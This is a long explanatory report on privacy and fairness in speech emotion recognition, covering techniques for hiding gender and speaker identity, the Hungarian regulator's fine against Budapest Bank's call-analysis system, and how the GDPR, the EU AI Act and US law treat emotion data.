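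Simai and colleagues also prove that erasure is complete if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is fully independent of the trait. But the proof assumes that the trait is independent of everything else worth keeping, and they acknowledge that otherwise no method can both remove the trait and preserve the rest. Emotional speech breaks this assumption because pitch and loudness carry both emotion and gender. A simulation by Simai and colleagues suggests that a small overlap between the trait and the rest does only a little damage. Both teams worked with text, and the size of the overlap in the representations of speech emotion models is not yet known.

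### Separating, filtering and disguising the voice

Another approach is a model that separates a recording into independent parts and passes on only some of them. *Privacy-preserving Voice Analysis via Disentangled Representations* describes such a filter, which runs before the recording reaches the cloud. It separates the parts partly by timing, because speech sounds change many times a second while the qualities of the speaker's voice last for the whole utterance. The user picks a privacy level, and the filter rebuilds the sound from the parts that level permits.

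| Privacy level | Speech recognition | Speaker verification | Emotion and gender recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Works | Blocked | Blocked |
| Moderate | Works | Works | Blocked |
| Low | Works | Works | Works |

Before filtering, attackers inferred sensitive traits with 40% to 99.4% accuracy. Filtering reduced their accuracy to about chance and kept accuracy on the permitted tasks above 99%. These results are much better than adversarial training has achieved for emotion models, but the filter's task is easier because it hides emotion along with gender. The only setting that lets emotion through filters nothing. Hiding gender while keeping emotion would probably be harder, because both tend to last for a whole sentence, so timing would do little to separate them.

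*Privacy Enhanced Speech Emotion Communication using Deep Learning Aided Edge Computing* (Ali, ul Hassan and colleagues, 2021) describes a model meant to preserve emotion in speech data while suppressing information about the speaker's gender, identity and language. The model compresses 6,373 acoustic features per utterance to 512 numbers, using gradient reversal to suppress those three attributes. A server near the user does this before sending anything to the cloud. The researchers tested the model on acted speech in English, German, Italian and Turkish, with emotions sorted into positive and negative.

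| What reaches the cloud | Emotion | Gender | Membership | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 71.5% | 90.5% | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| Compressed only | 69.5% | 85.3% | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| Compressed, with gradient reversal | 68.7% | 71.2% | 54.1% | 60.1% |

Gradient reversal protected privacy far more than compression did, and it lowered emotion recognition by less than one further point. Membership inference came close to chance, but an attacker could still predict gender correctly 71% of the time. The nearby server also receives the original features, from which gender can be predicted 90.5% of the time, so users have to trust whoever runs it. Running the same small network on the phone would remove the need for that trust.

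Adding noise to the recording is simpler, but how well it protects the speaker depends on what the attacker knows. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) examines small disturbances designed to mislead speaker recognition programs. An attacker who knew nothing about the method could not remove them, but a well-informed one removed nearly all of them and restored the original speech. The random noise that differential privacy adds to model updates is safer in this respect because its protection does not depend on keeping the method secret.

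Users can also disguise their own emotions. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses Against Emotion Inference Attacks* (2025) tests this with the pitch and tempo sliders in a popular phone app. The study edited acted clips, mostly from one man and one woman in each collection, and gave them to GPT-4o and to a small neural network that was 97% accurate on unedited speech. It concludes that both models consistently failed to recognise the emotion.

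The study's own data are less clear-cut, since for one RAVDESS actor the small network was still right about 7 of 26 edited clips and GPT-4o was right about 5. The study also describes no attacker trained on edited speech, and it leaves to later work whether signal processing could undo the edits and whether the edits hide gender or identity. Raising the pitch and tempo can also make a friendly message sound angry or disgusted to the recipient. In a call centre, a mistaken label of anger could harm the caller more than a correct label would.

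### The conflict with fairness

Hiding gender can reduce a model's accuracy more for one gender than for the other. On the MSP-Improv dataset, Jaiswal and Mower Provost's defence lowered activation recognition from 62% to 57% for women and from 65% to 64% for men. On MuSE, it fell by three points for both. They found no consistent pattern across datasets, so a developer cannot predict which gender will lose more accuracy and has to check each model.

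In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared 13 ways of making speech emotion models fairer to men and women, including gradient reversal. They deliberately skewed the training data by gender. In MSP-Podcast, for example, they kept 3,357 angry clips by men and 167 by women, and 102 sad clips by men and 2,051 by women. They then measured two kinds of unfairness. The parity gap is the difference in how often the model assigns an emotion to men and to women, whether or not the label is right. The detection gap is the difference in how often it recognises an emotion that is present.

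A model can have no parity gap and still detect anger much better in one group than in another. Suppose that 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are angry, and the model labels 20 people in each group as angry, so the parity gap is zero. But if 18 of the men and 6 of the women it labels are angry, it detects 90% of the angry men and 30% of the angry women.

| MSP-Podcast, WavLM encoder | Emotion score (macro-F1) | Parity gap | Detection gap |
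|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data, no correction | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Extra weight for the rarer gender | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Best detection gap without gender labels | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Balanced data, no correction | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Gradient reversal made the model assign emotions to men and women at similar rates, but it nearly tripled the detection gap. Lin and colleagues attribute the wider gap to clips that express several emotions at once, where removing gender may disturb the links between emotions. The skewed data may also have contributed, because when nearly all the angry speakers are men and nearly all the sad ones are women, an encoder that discards gender may discard much of what it learned about anger and sadness. Lin and colleagues compared the methods only at this twenty-to-one imbalance, so the harm could be much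 smaller in a more typical collection. Balanced data gave the same detection gap as the best correction and a better emotion score.

The corrections that worked best all required each speaker's gender. Measuring the detection gap between men and women requires it too, so a company that never records gender, and whose model has forgotten it, cannot find out whether the model fails women more often than men. Adversarial training also requires developers to collect labels for the trait they want the model to forget, such as gender, because the classifier learns from those labels.

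The developer could train and test on recordings from volunteers who state their gender, age and accent, without collecting this information from every user. This works only as far as the volunteers resemble the users. It is also much harder for traits such as illness or ethnicity, where the groups are smaller and people have more reason to keep the information private.

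## What happened when a bank analysed its customers' emotions?

Outsiders rarely learn how a company uses emotion recognition on its customers, but the Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, published its decision on Budapest Bank's system. NAIH came across the software while dealing with another matter, opened an investigation in 2021 and ruled against the bank on 8 February 2022 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

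NAIH's own summary, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is on the website of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Most other details available in English come from law firms that followed the case.

### What the software did

The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night the software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to mark people for a call-back, in which customer service would try to find out what was wrong. The system kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

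Chambers' *The Current Regulatory Framework for AI-driven Voice Analytics* (2022), a guide by lawyers at the firm CMS, reports that the software measured how fast and loudly people spoke, their pitch and the length of their pauses. The law firm Lewis Silkin says it also measured silences and people talking over each other. The developer kept the rest of the method as a trade secret, and the bank did not know which characteristics determined the ranking. The bank therefore could not have explained to a customer why they ranked near the top, or easily checked whether the ranking partly reflected sex, age or accent.

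According to the official summary, employees used the results to choose whom to call, but the CMS lawyers write that the bank selected call-backs at random while the software ranked the calls. If the lawyers are right, the ranking had less influence on who got a call, though the software still analysed everyone.

A recorded call also contains the employee's voice. The bank had nearly 180 call-centre staff, and it wanted the software to make them more efficient, help rate the quality of their work and improve their communication skills. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank analysed employees' voices to measure their performance without any system of protections for them. NAIH ordered the bank to limit this analysis to what its purpose required and to inform the staff properly.

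### What the bank told its customers

According to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, the bank's privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention. At the start of a call, the bank did not tell customers that it would analyse their voices and evaluate their emotions, or that it might call them back as a result.

The bank explained that this information would make the introduction to each call too long. The CMS lawyers estimate that reading out a detailed notice would take at least 10 to 15 minutes. They suggest a short recorded message telling callers about the analysis and where to find the full notice. Anyone who objected could tell the operator, who would exclude that call. They also suggest telling customers when a call-back results from the software's analysis.

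### What the authority found

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. The bank relied on its "legitimate interest" in keeping customers and running its operations more efficiently. To use this ground, an organisation must identify its interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned.

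The bank's legitimate interest test did little more than conclude that the analysis was necessary. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the test ignored proportionality and the customers' interests, and did not separate the bank's two purposes. NAIH added that an organisation cannot use legitimate interest as a "last resort" when no other legal ground applies. The bank had argued that it could manage with fewer customer service staff, but NAIH held that this was "not in itself a proportionate and adequate reason" to override people's fundamental rights.

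The lawyers disagree about what legal ground would have been valid. The DLA Piper lawyers report that NAIH accepted only freely given, informed consent for analysing emotions in a voice. The CMS lawyers call this a hint, and think legitimate interest could still work if customers know about the analysis in advance and can refuse it. The choice would affect most callers, because the software could analyse people who say nothing under the CMS reading but not under DLA Piper's.

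Leaving out this information breached the GDPR's transparency rules. NAIH also found a breach of purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation must collect data for stated purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. The bank had told customers that its purposes concerned quality and complaints, but it was also trying to stop them from leaving.

Customers had no way to object either, because the system had no technical means of excluding anyone. The bank knew this when it planned and ran the system. The GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest, although an organisation can sometimes override them. If they object to direct marketing, the organisation must always stop using their data for it. NAIH treated calling unhappy customers to retain them as marketing, so the bank had violated this absolute right as well.

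The bank recognised the dangers before the regulator did. In its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, it concluded that the analysis was high-risk and could be used to profile and score people. But the bank proposed nothing substantial to reduce the risk, and the safeguards it listed, such as informing customers and letting them object, were not put into practice.

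Lewis Silkin also reports that NAIH found unlawful automated decision-making. That seems doubtful, because NAIH's official list of breaches does not include Article 22, the GDPR's rule on decisions made solely by machines. Bank employees still decided whom to call, and the breaches it did list did not depend on who made the decision.

NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints, or about €650,000 in the official conversion. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the other processing only if that processing complied with the GDPR. It did not rule that analysing recorded calls with AI is always unlawful.

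### How well did the software work?

NAIH called the software's effectiveness "highly questionable" because the software had found no recognisable emotion in 91.96% of cases.

The figure is not an error rate. Most people who phone a bank may be fairly calm, and a perfect system would then also find no strong emotion in most calls. The figure also does not show how often the software was right about the other 8%. The CMS lawyers suggest a more favourable interpretation, that finding even 10% of angry or desperate customers would be a significant benefit. But the 8% is a share of all cases, and some of those callers may have sounded happy, so the software could have found a much higher or much lower share of the angry customers.

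The figure is better evidence about proportionality, since the bank analysed the emotions of all its callers to get a result for about one in twelve. Lewis Silkin reports that NAIH considered the technology unsuitable for achieving the bank's aims proportionately. (The translation in the Chambers guide has "suitable", which must be a slip, since the rest of the passage criticises the software.) According to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case*, NAIH would accept AI assessment of people's emotions only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as the treatment of some patients.

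Emotions are also hard to recognise in telephone calls. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) point out in *EU law and emotion data* that researchers have mostly studied emotional speech in clean, full-bandwidth laboratory recordings, and that compression, filtering and noise significantly reduce accuracy. Phone calls commonly have all three.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose. A rough ranking may be good enough for choosing whom to call back, since a mistake means an unnecessary phone call, but it is much less acceptable for judging an employee's work. NAIH did not list the accuracy rule among the bank's breaches. Instead, it counted the software's weakness against the bank in the balancing of interests. That may be easier for a regulator to argue, because the regulator does not have to establish what each caller felt.

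### Is an inferred emotion personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An inferred emotion therefore qualifies if someone can connect it to an individual, even if the inference is wrong.

Some systems may fall outside the law because they do not identify anyone. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga describe a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements according to the age, gender and mood of passers-by. Retailers have argued that estimating customers' emotions falls outside the law for the same reason, and some data protection authorities seem to agree. The argument is much weaker for call centres and job interviews, where the organisation usually knows who is speaking.

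Budapest Bank said its system stored no identifiable data. NAIH rejected this because staff could use each call's unique number to trace the customer and could also replay the recording. Removing the number might not have been enough, because the voice itself can identify the caller.

### When does stricter protection apply?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, political opinions and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. The list is exhaustive and does not include emotion.

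Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that protection depends on what the system measures to detect the emotion:

| What the system analyses | Is the input a special category? |
|---|---|
| Words in a message | No |
| Tone of voice or facial expression, to infer emotion | No |
| A voice or face, to identify the person uniquely | Yes, biometric data |
| Heart rate, blood pressure or skin conductance | Yes, health data |

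So if a program uses a sensor's reading of an employee's heart rate to infer nervousness, the heart rate has special protection, but if it infers the same nervousness from the employee's voice, neither the voice nor the result does. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga argue that emotion data should have its own specific protection because it is so closely tied to a person's inner life.

The biometric rule depends on why a company processes data, whereas the experiments in earlier sections measured what an attacker could do with it. The representation an emotion model stores may identify a person as well as a voiceprint does, but the rule does not cover it while the company uses it only to label emotion. *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* (2022) describes a related gap. If a company identifies people by username and then classifies their voices or faces, Article 9 does not treat this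 as biometric identification. The paper also warns that a company collecting many high-quality recordings may end up with data that reveals health, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

The CMS lawyers read NAIH's decision as suggesting that a customer's voice, and results such as emotion or mental state, could count as health data. They advise companies not to record the cause of a customer's difficulty. If a customer has a speech impediment, for example, the company should note only that the speech was hard to understand. This keeps the diagnosis out of the written record, but software could still detect the impediment from the recording later.

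### Sensitive facts that are only inferred

Six months after the bank decision, the EU's highest court ruled on sensitive information that a record reveals only indirectly. The case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), came from Lithuania, where officials had to declare their private interests for publication online. A declaration could name a spouse or partner, and readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from that name.

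The Court of Justice held that personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" belongs to the special categories. According to the law firm Matheson, this broad interpretation covers any information that may reveal someone's health, ethnic origin or other protected characteristics.

The ruling does not make the label "angry" special category data, because an angry call to a bank reveals almost nothing about the caller's health. A long record of one person sounding sad, slow and quiet could reveal more, since clinicians look for similar signs in depression. If an employer or insurer could infer illness from that record, there is a good argument that it is health data, even though nobody entered a diagnosis. On this reading, Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga are right that emotion as such is not a special category, but a particular set of emotion labels could still be special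 category data.

It is hard to decide which recordings Article 9 should cover. Software can predict accent from most voices, and accent may suggest ethnic origin. If the possibility of such an inference were enough, nearly every recorded phone call would need an Article 9 exception, including calls that nobody analyses. A narrower rule might apply only when an organisation draws the sensitive inference or is likely to. That would be easier to comply with, but it would give little protection against someone who later obtains the recordings and draws the inference themselves.

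Whether emotion data counts as a special category of data also affects advertising. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from targeting advertisements using profiles based on special categories of data. If a user's sadness is not special data, this ban does not stop a platform from using it to sell them a video game. Platforms must disclose the main criteria behind an advertisement, but Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga note that they could leave out emotion if it were only a secondary criterion.

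### What a lawful system would have to disclose

A bank could comply with the GDPR's notice rules without telling a caller that the software had labelled them angry. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga distinguish data that people provide, or that an organisation observes, from data that it infers. For inferred data, regulators' guidance requires the organisation to state its purpose and the category of data, so the bank could announce just that it infers emotions from calls and why.

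The GDPR also gives people the right to request a copy of their personal data, which should help a caller who suspects a mistake. But the caller has to know about the analysis and ask in time. Budapest Bank's customers did not know about it, and the bank stored the results with the recordings for only 45 days.

### Enforcement since 2022

A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. The fine was still Hungary's largest under the GDPR in May 2026, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026). NAIH's fines in all of 2025 totalled about 98 million forints, less than half of what Budapest Bank had to pay.

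NAIH went on to review banks' use of AI in 2025, including where they got their training data, how they checked a model's accuracy, how they removed or disguised identities, and how they controlled "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval. The review was not specifically about emotion recognition. NAIH also fined an electronics manufacturer 7 million forints for filming employees during their breaks. Most of its decisions are not public, so its published cases show only part of what companies do.

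### Emotion analysis in 2026

Employees are now a major target of commercial emotion recognition. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* summarises an investigation by journalist Ellen Cushing. The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents' voices. Burger King is piloting a headset chatbot that rates how friendly employees are to customers. Framery, a furniture maker, has tested office chairs with sensors that measure heart rate, breathing and nervousness. Imentiv sells emotional analysis for hiring.

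MetLife's monitoring is in use, Burger King's is a pilot and Framery's was a test. The chair's heart-rate readings would be health data under the GDPR and the agents' tone of voice probably would not, so the two would be treated differently. The EU's AI Act has since banned emotion recognition at work except for medical and safety purposes. The software company MorphCast responded by moving its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area.

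Patents are much weaker evidence of what companies do. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (21 August 2026) lists filings by Microsoft on body language and expressions in meetings, by Amazon on tracking emotions through the voice and by Nvidia on inferring emotions from audio. It notes that most patents never become products. The academic literature sometimes blurs the distinction between patents and products. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, for example, include a Spotify patent and an Amazon patent for Alexa among their "real-world applications".

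Meta's patent application has attracted the most attention this year. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* (2026) reports that Meta filed it in December 2025 and that it became public on 2 July 2026. The application describes a wearable device that would record the user's voice and surroundings all day, transcribe the speech, and use a model to determine emotion from "verbal and nonverbal cues". The stated aim is to adapt workouts to the user's mood.

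The headline's "patents" is inaccurate because the application had not yet been granted when eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* covered it. A patent also doesn't mean that a product exists. A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company often files patents on concepts that "may or may not be implemented". The Next Web (2026) considers the filing too specific to be speculation, pointing to details such as tracking whether users take their medication. This argument is weak because applicants have good reason to describe an invention in detail whether or not they intend to build it.

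Amazon sold a similar device, the Halo fitness band, which launched in 2020 with a microphone and analysed the wearer's tone of voice. After a public backlash, Amazon left the microphone out of the next model in 2021, and it discontinued the whole line in 2023. A company can therefore bring voice-based emotion tracking to market, but the Halo's short life is a reason not to assume that Meta will.

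## What do the laws on AI and biometric data say about emotion recognition?

When NAIH ruled against Budapest Bank in 2022, it had to rely on general data protection law because the EU had no rules specifically on emotion recognition. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), known as the AI Act, introduced such rules. It bans some emotion recognition, sets conditions for the rest, and doesn't cover software that uses only written text.

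### What counts as emotion recognition

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" (people, not companies) from their biometric data.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) define "emotions" broadly, including anger, sadness, embarrassment and amusement. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that warns a drowsy driver is not an emotion recognition system. Software that reports an obvious expression, such as a smile, a whisper or a raised voice, also falls outside the definition unless it uses the expression to infer an emotion. A call-centre tool that shows a supervisor the words "raised voice" is therefore not covered, even though a supervisor who sees them beside the same name every day will infer anger anyway.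 A tool that shows "angry" is covered, even if it calls the result an "angry attitude".

Emotion is also hard to distinguish from illness. The draft does not count identifying whether someone is sick as emotion recognition, although depression and sadness can sound alike.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act's rules on emotion recognition have different start dates. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before those requirements were due to start.

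| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Sellers and users | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about the system | The organisation using it | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Mainly the developer, partly the user | 2 December 2027 |

The Act classifies all emotion recognition systems that it does not ban as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity.

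Many existing systems may never have to meet these requirements. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that buys call-analysis software in November 2027 could therefore go on using it for years. Read literally, the exemption covers everything in the Act except the bans, so it might even free older systems from the duty to inform people. Relying on that reading would be risky, because the Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for that duty without distinguishing older systems.

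According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation must tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, at the latest when they are first exposed to it. The Act does not require the organisation to explain why it uses the system or what else it does with the data, but data protection law does. The duty to give notice applies even if the software analyses recordings later, as Budapest Bank's did each night. One sentence at the start of a call could be enough, so the bank's complaint that a full explanation would take too long would carry little weight here. Giving notice does not make an unlawful system lawful. The police do not have to give notice where the law permits them to use such systems to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

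### The ban at work and in education

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Two days after the ban took effect, the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

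*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, to cover recruitment and any physical or virtual place where people work. They also count admissions as part of "education". The ban exists partly because the science is weak and partly because of the imbalance of power, since employees and students can rarely refuse.

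The exceptions are narrow under the guidelines. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and general monitoring of well-being, such as detecting stress or burnout, does not qualify. The safety exception covers life and health but not property, so an employer cannot use it to look for fraud. Data collected under either exception may not be used for any other purpose.

The Commission's guidelines may have loosened the ban in one respect. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), they seem to allow emotion recognition for staff training, as long as the results do not reach the human resources department or affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The Act does not mention this exception, and a court could easily reject it. Employees would also find it hard to check whether a manager had seen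 their results.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers software that infers intentions, for example by predicting from an employee's face in video meetings that the employee is about to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it may not, because the definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions but the ban mentions only emotions. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines do extend the ban to intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority also thinks the ban covers them.

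### Why so much depends on "biometric data"

The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The pitch, loudness and pauses that software measures in an identifiable person's voice fit this definition, as does typing rhythm. The words a person types do not, and both the Future of Privacy Forum and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* report that the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text.

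The GDPR's definition is narrower, covering only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. In a footnote to the 2025 guidelines, the Commission takes the position that the Act's own, wider definition applies. But one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, requires readers to interpret the term "in the light of" the GDPR. If a court adopted the narrower definition, an employer could argue that the ban does not apply to its software because the software only labels emotions and cannot identify anyone.

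The experiments on leakage would weaken that argument. The GDPR's definition covers data that *allow* identification, and representations built for other tasks often allow it, as the tests on depression detectors showed. An employer that relied on the narrow definition might therefore have to show that its model had discarded the speaker's identity, and researchers have found identity very hard to remove.

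Transcripts are a more practical way around the ban. A company can record its employees, convert the speech to text, delete the audio, and have a language model label the text as positive or negative. Because the software infers emotion from the words alone, the Commission's exclusion of written text seems to cover this practice, although a court might see it as circumvention.

### Four cases

| Case | Biometric data? | Position under the AI Act |
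|---|---|---|
| A call centre scores its agents' voices for emotion | Yes | Banned, apart from the narrow exceptions |
| It scores its customers' voices | Yes | Allowed with notice; high-risk |
| An employer scores the wording of staff emails | No | Outside the emotion rules; possibly high-risk as staff monitoring |
| A chatbot notices sadness in typed messages | No | Outside the emotion rules |

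**The agents.** In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives almost exactly this case as an example of the ban: a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track emotions such as anger in its employees. Anonymising the agents' voices first would probably not help, since an employer assessing its staff has to attach each score to a name.

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace does not protect customers who phone a call centre. The European Commission's 2026 draft lists analysing their emotions as high-risk, whether the company wants statistics on satisfaction or a signal to pass an angry caller to a human agent, and whether or not the software is meant to identify the caller. The AI Act would therefore not have stopped Budapest Bank from analysing its customers, provided that it told them. The strongest objections to the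 bank's system still come from the GDPR.

A call recording contains both voices, so a company that analyses only its customers has to separate them reliably. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the 2025 guidelines address this briefly, stating that companies should make sure they track no employees and have sufficient safeguards. Even if the voices are separated perfectly, a manager could rank agents by how angry their customers sound. The ban seems not to apply to this, because the software has not inferred any employee's emotion, even though employees are still being judged. The ranking might count as staff monitoring, which the Act separately treats as high-risk.

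An employer that scores its staff's emails for frustration is inferring emotions at work, which the EU AI Act's ban was meant to prevent. The ban doesn't apply if the software uses only the words, but it would if the software also used typing speed and rhythm. Software that monitors and evaluates employees' performance or behaviour is high-risk whatever data it uses, so from December 2027 the email system may have to meet the same requirements as voice analysis of customers. Until then, the main limits are the GDPR and national employment law.

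The emotion rules don't protect a user who types "I can't stop crying" to a chatbot, even if the chatbot labels the message as sad or stores it. The provider has to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for supervising chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model.

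The Commission's draft does not class AI companions as high-risk in general, but says that one intended to recognise emotions from voice or video calls might be. The word "intended" matters because a general audio model can label a caller's emotion when asked, whether or not its developer advertised that ability. The Future of Privacy Forum finds similar uncertainty about whether the workplace ban covers a meeting transcriber that can infer emotions as a secondary function.

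The four cases show that the Act's categories do not match how much a system can reveal about people. Voice systems face the strictest rules, although language models can often infer more from ordinary writing than audio models can from a voice. Excluding text makes more sense if the aim is to stop employers from monitoring people's faces and voices than if it is to limit what employers can learn about them.

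### What the Act does about leaked traits

The Act regulates systems mainly by their purpose. If an emotion model's representation happens to reveal gender, that alone does not make the model subject to the rules on sorting people by gender, because it was not built for that purpose. Those rules apply when someone uses the data to sort people by gender.

The Act calls this biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data, unless doing so is a strictly necessary part of another commercial service. The legal consequences depend on the trait.

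| Trait inferred from the voice | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Banned |
| Ethnic origin, health | High-risk; people must be told |
| Age, gender | People must be told |

The European Commission reasons that sorting people by age or gender is not high-risk because these are not special categories of data under the GDPR. One of its examples is a company that works out customers' gender from their keystrokes to personalise advertising. The Commission still expects organisations to tell people whenever they are sorted this way, including by age or gender. A call centre that used its emotion model's representation to sort callers by gender would therefore have to inform them, but one that only stored the representation would not have to tell them it could be used to do so.

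Inferring race is banned and inferring ethnic origin is classed as high-risk. This distinction will be hard to apply to voices because a speaker's accent can be evidence of both.

A few of the Act's general requirements touch on leakage. Developers of high-risk systems must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and a regulator could reasonably expect that to include leaks that researchers have demonstrated in similar models. The Act also requires protection, where appropriate, against attacks on a model's confidentiality, and a recital mentions membership inference. This cybersecurity rule is aimed at outsiders, so it does little to stop an operator from looking for more in its own data. It also sets no limit on how accurately an attacker can predict a speaker's gender or age. These requirements will not apply to voice emotion systems until December 2027.

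The 2026 amendments ease the conflict between hiding a trait and checking a model for bias. A new article in the Future of Life Institute's text lets developers process special categories of data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Developers must restrict access to the data, not share it with anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

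### The argument over a wider ban

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research centre in Washington, wants emotion recognition banned in all settings. EPIC (2024) argued for this in comments to the Dutch data protection authority, which had asked how to interpret the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education.

Part of the argument is that the technology does not work. EPIC cites a review of more than 1,000 studies which found that facial movements are not reliable signs of particular emotions and that their meaning varies with context and culture. It also points to racial bias, since some systems more often label black people's faces as angry or aggressive. This evidence is mainly about faces. EPIC's best example for voices is an aggression detector that the news organisation ProPublica analysed in 2019. Its developers had trained it in a Dutch pub district. Schools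 in the United States installed it, and it responded to cheering, loud laughter and coughing.

EPIC is right that software cannot reliably tell what someone feels. But its claim that these systems will never do what their makers promise goes further than the evidence on speech, where models predict the emotion that listeners hear at rates well above chance. The argument from inaccuracy also gets weaker as models improve. EPIC's other argument is that constant monitoring discourages people from expressing themselves, creates stores of intimate data, and tempts institutions to reuse that data. This argument does not depend on accuracy, and the evidence on leakage supports it.

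EPIC calls for a ban on emotion recognition everywhere, but nearly all its examples come from schools and workplaces, where the EU ban already applies. They are much weaker support for a ban covering a bank's customers, who can sometimes go elsewhere. In one of its examples of reuse, schools revealed pupils' sexual orientation to their parents, but the information came from monitoring the pupils' searches, not from emotion recognition.

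The EU's own data protection bodies took a position close to EPIC's. In a joint opinion on the draft Act, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called using AI to infer people's emotions "highly undesirable" and said it should be prohibited, except for well-specified health and research uses. Legislators chose a narrower ban.

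Health is the best reason not to ban emotion recognition completely. A therapist might want to follow a patient's mood between appointments, and researchers cannot find out whether speech helps to detect depression without analysing the speech of depressed people. An exception like the one the data protection bodies proposed would cover most of these uses. It would not help someone who buys a smartwatch to track their own moods, a use the European Commission classes as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. The power imbalance that motivated the workplace ban is much smaller in that case, though the manufacturer may still receive the recordings.

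A wider ban would also protect privacy only in part. Companies would still record and transcribe calls, so they would still have the recordings and representations that reveal a speaker's traits. But they would have one less reason to collect them, and they could not build up the long histories of emotion labels that could suggest an illness.

Extending the ban to text would be harder still. Language models respond to the emotional content of a message as part of understanding it, so there is often no separate emotion classifier to switch off. A chatbot that had to ignore despair would also be unable to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service. A workable rule would probably have to limit which inferences about users' emotions companies record and what they do with them.

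### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The law that applies most directly to voice data is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers voiceprints but does not mention emotion. It regulates how companies collect, keep, profit from, disclose and protect biometric data, and requires them to notify people and obtain their written release.

In May 2026, voice professionals in Illinois filed nine related proposed class actions. According to Yelovets in *When a voice becomes data*, they allege that companies derived voiceprints from publicly available recordings and used them to develop voice and generative AI systems without the notice, releases, retention policies or safeguards that the law requires. These allegations have not been proven. The EU's AI Act prohibits building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately,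 but the law firm Wiggin points out that this ban does not cover voice samples, although the GDPR still applies to them.

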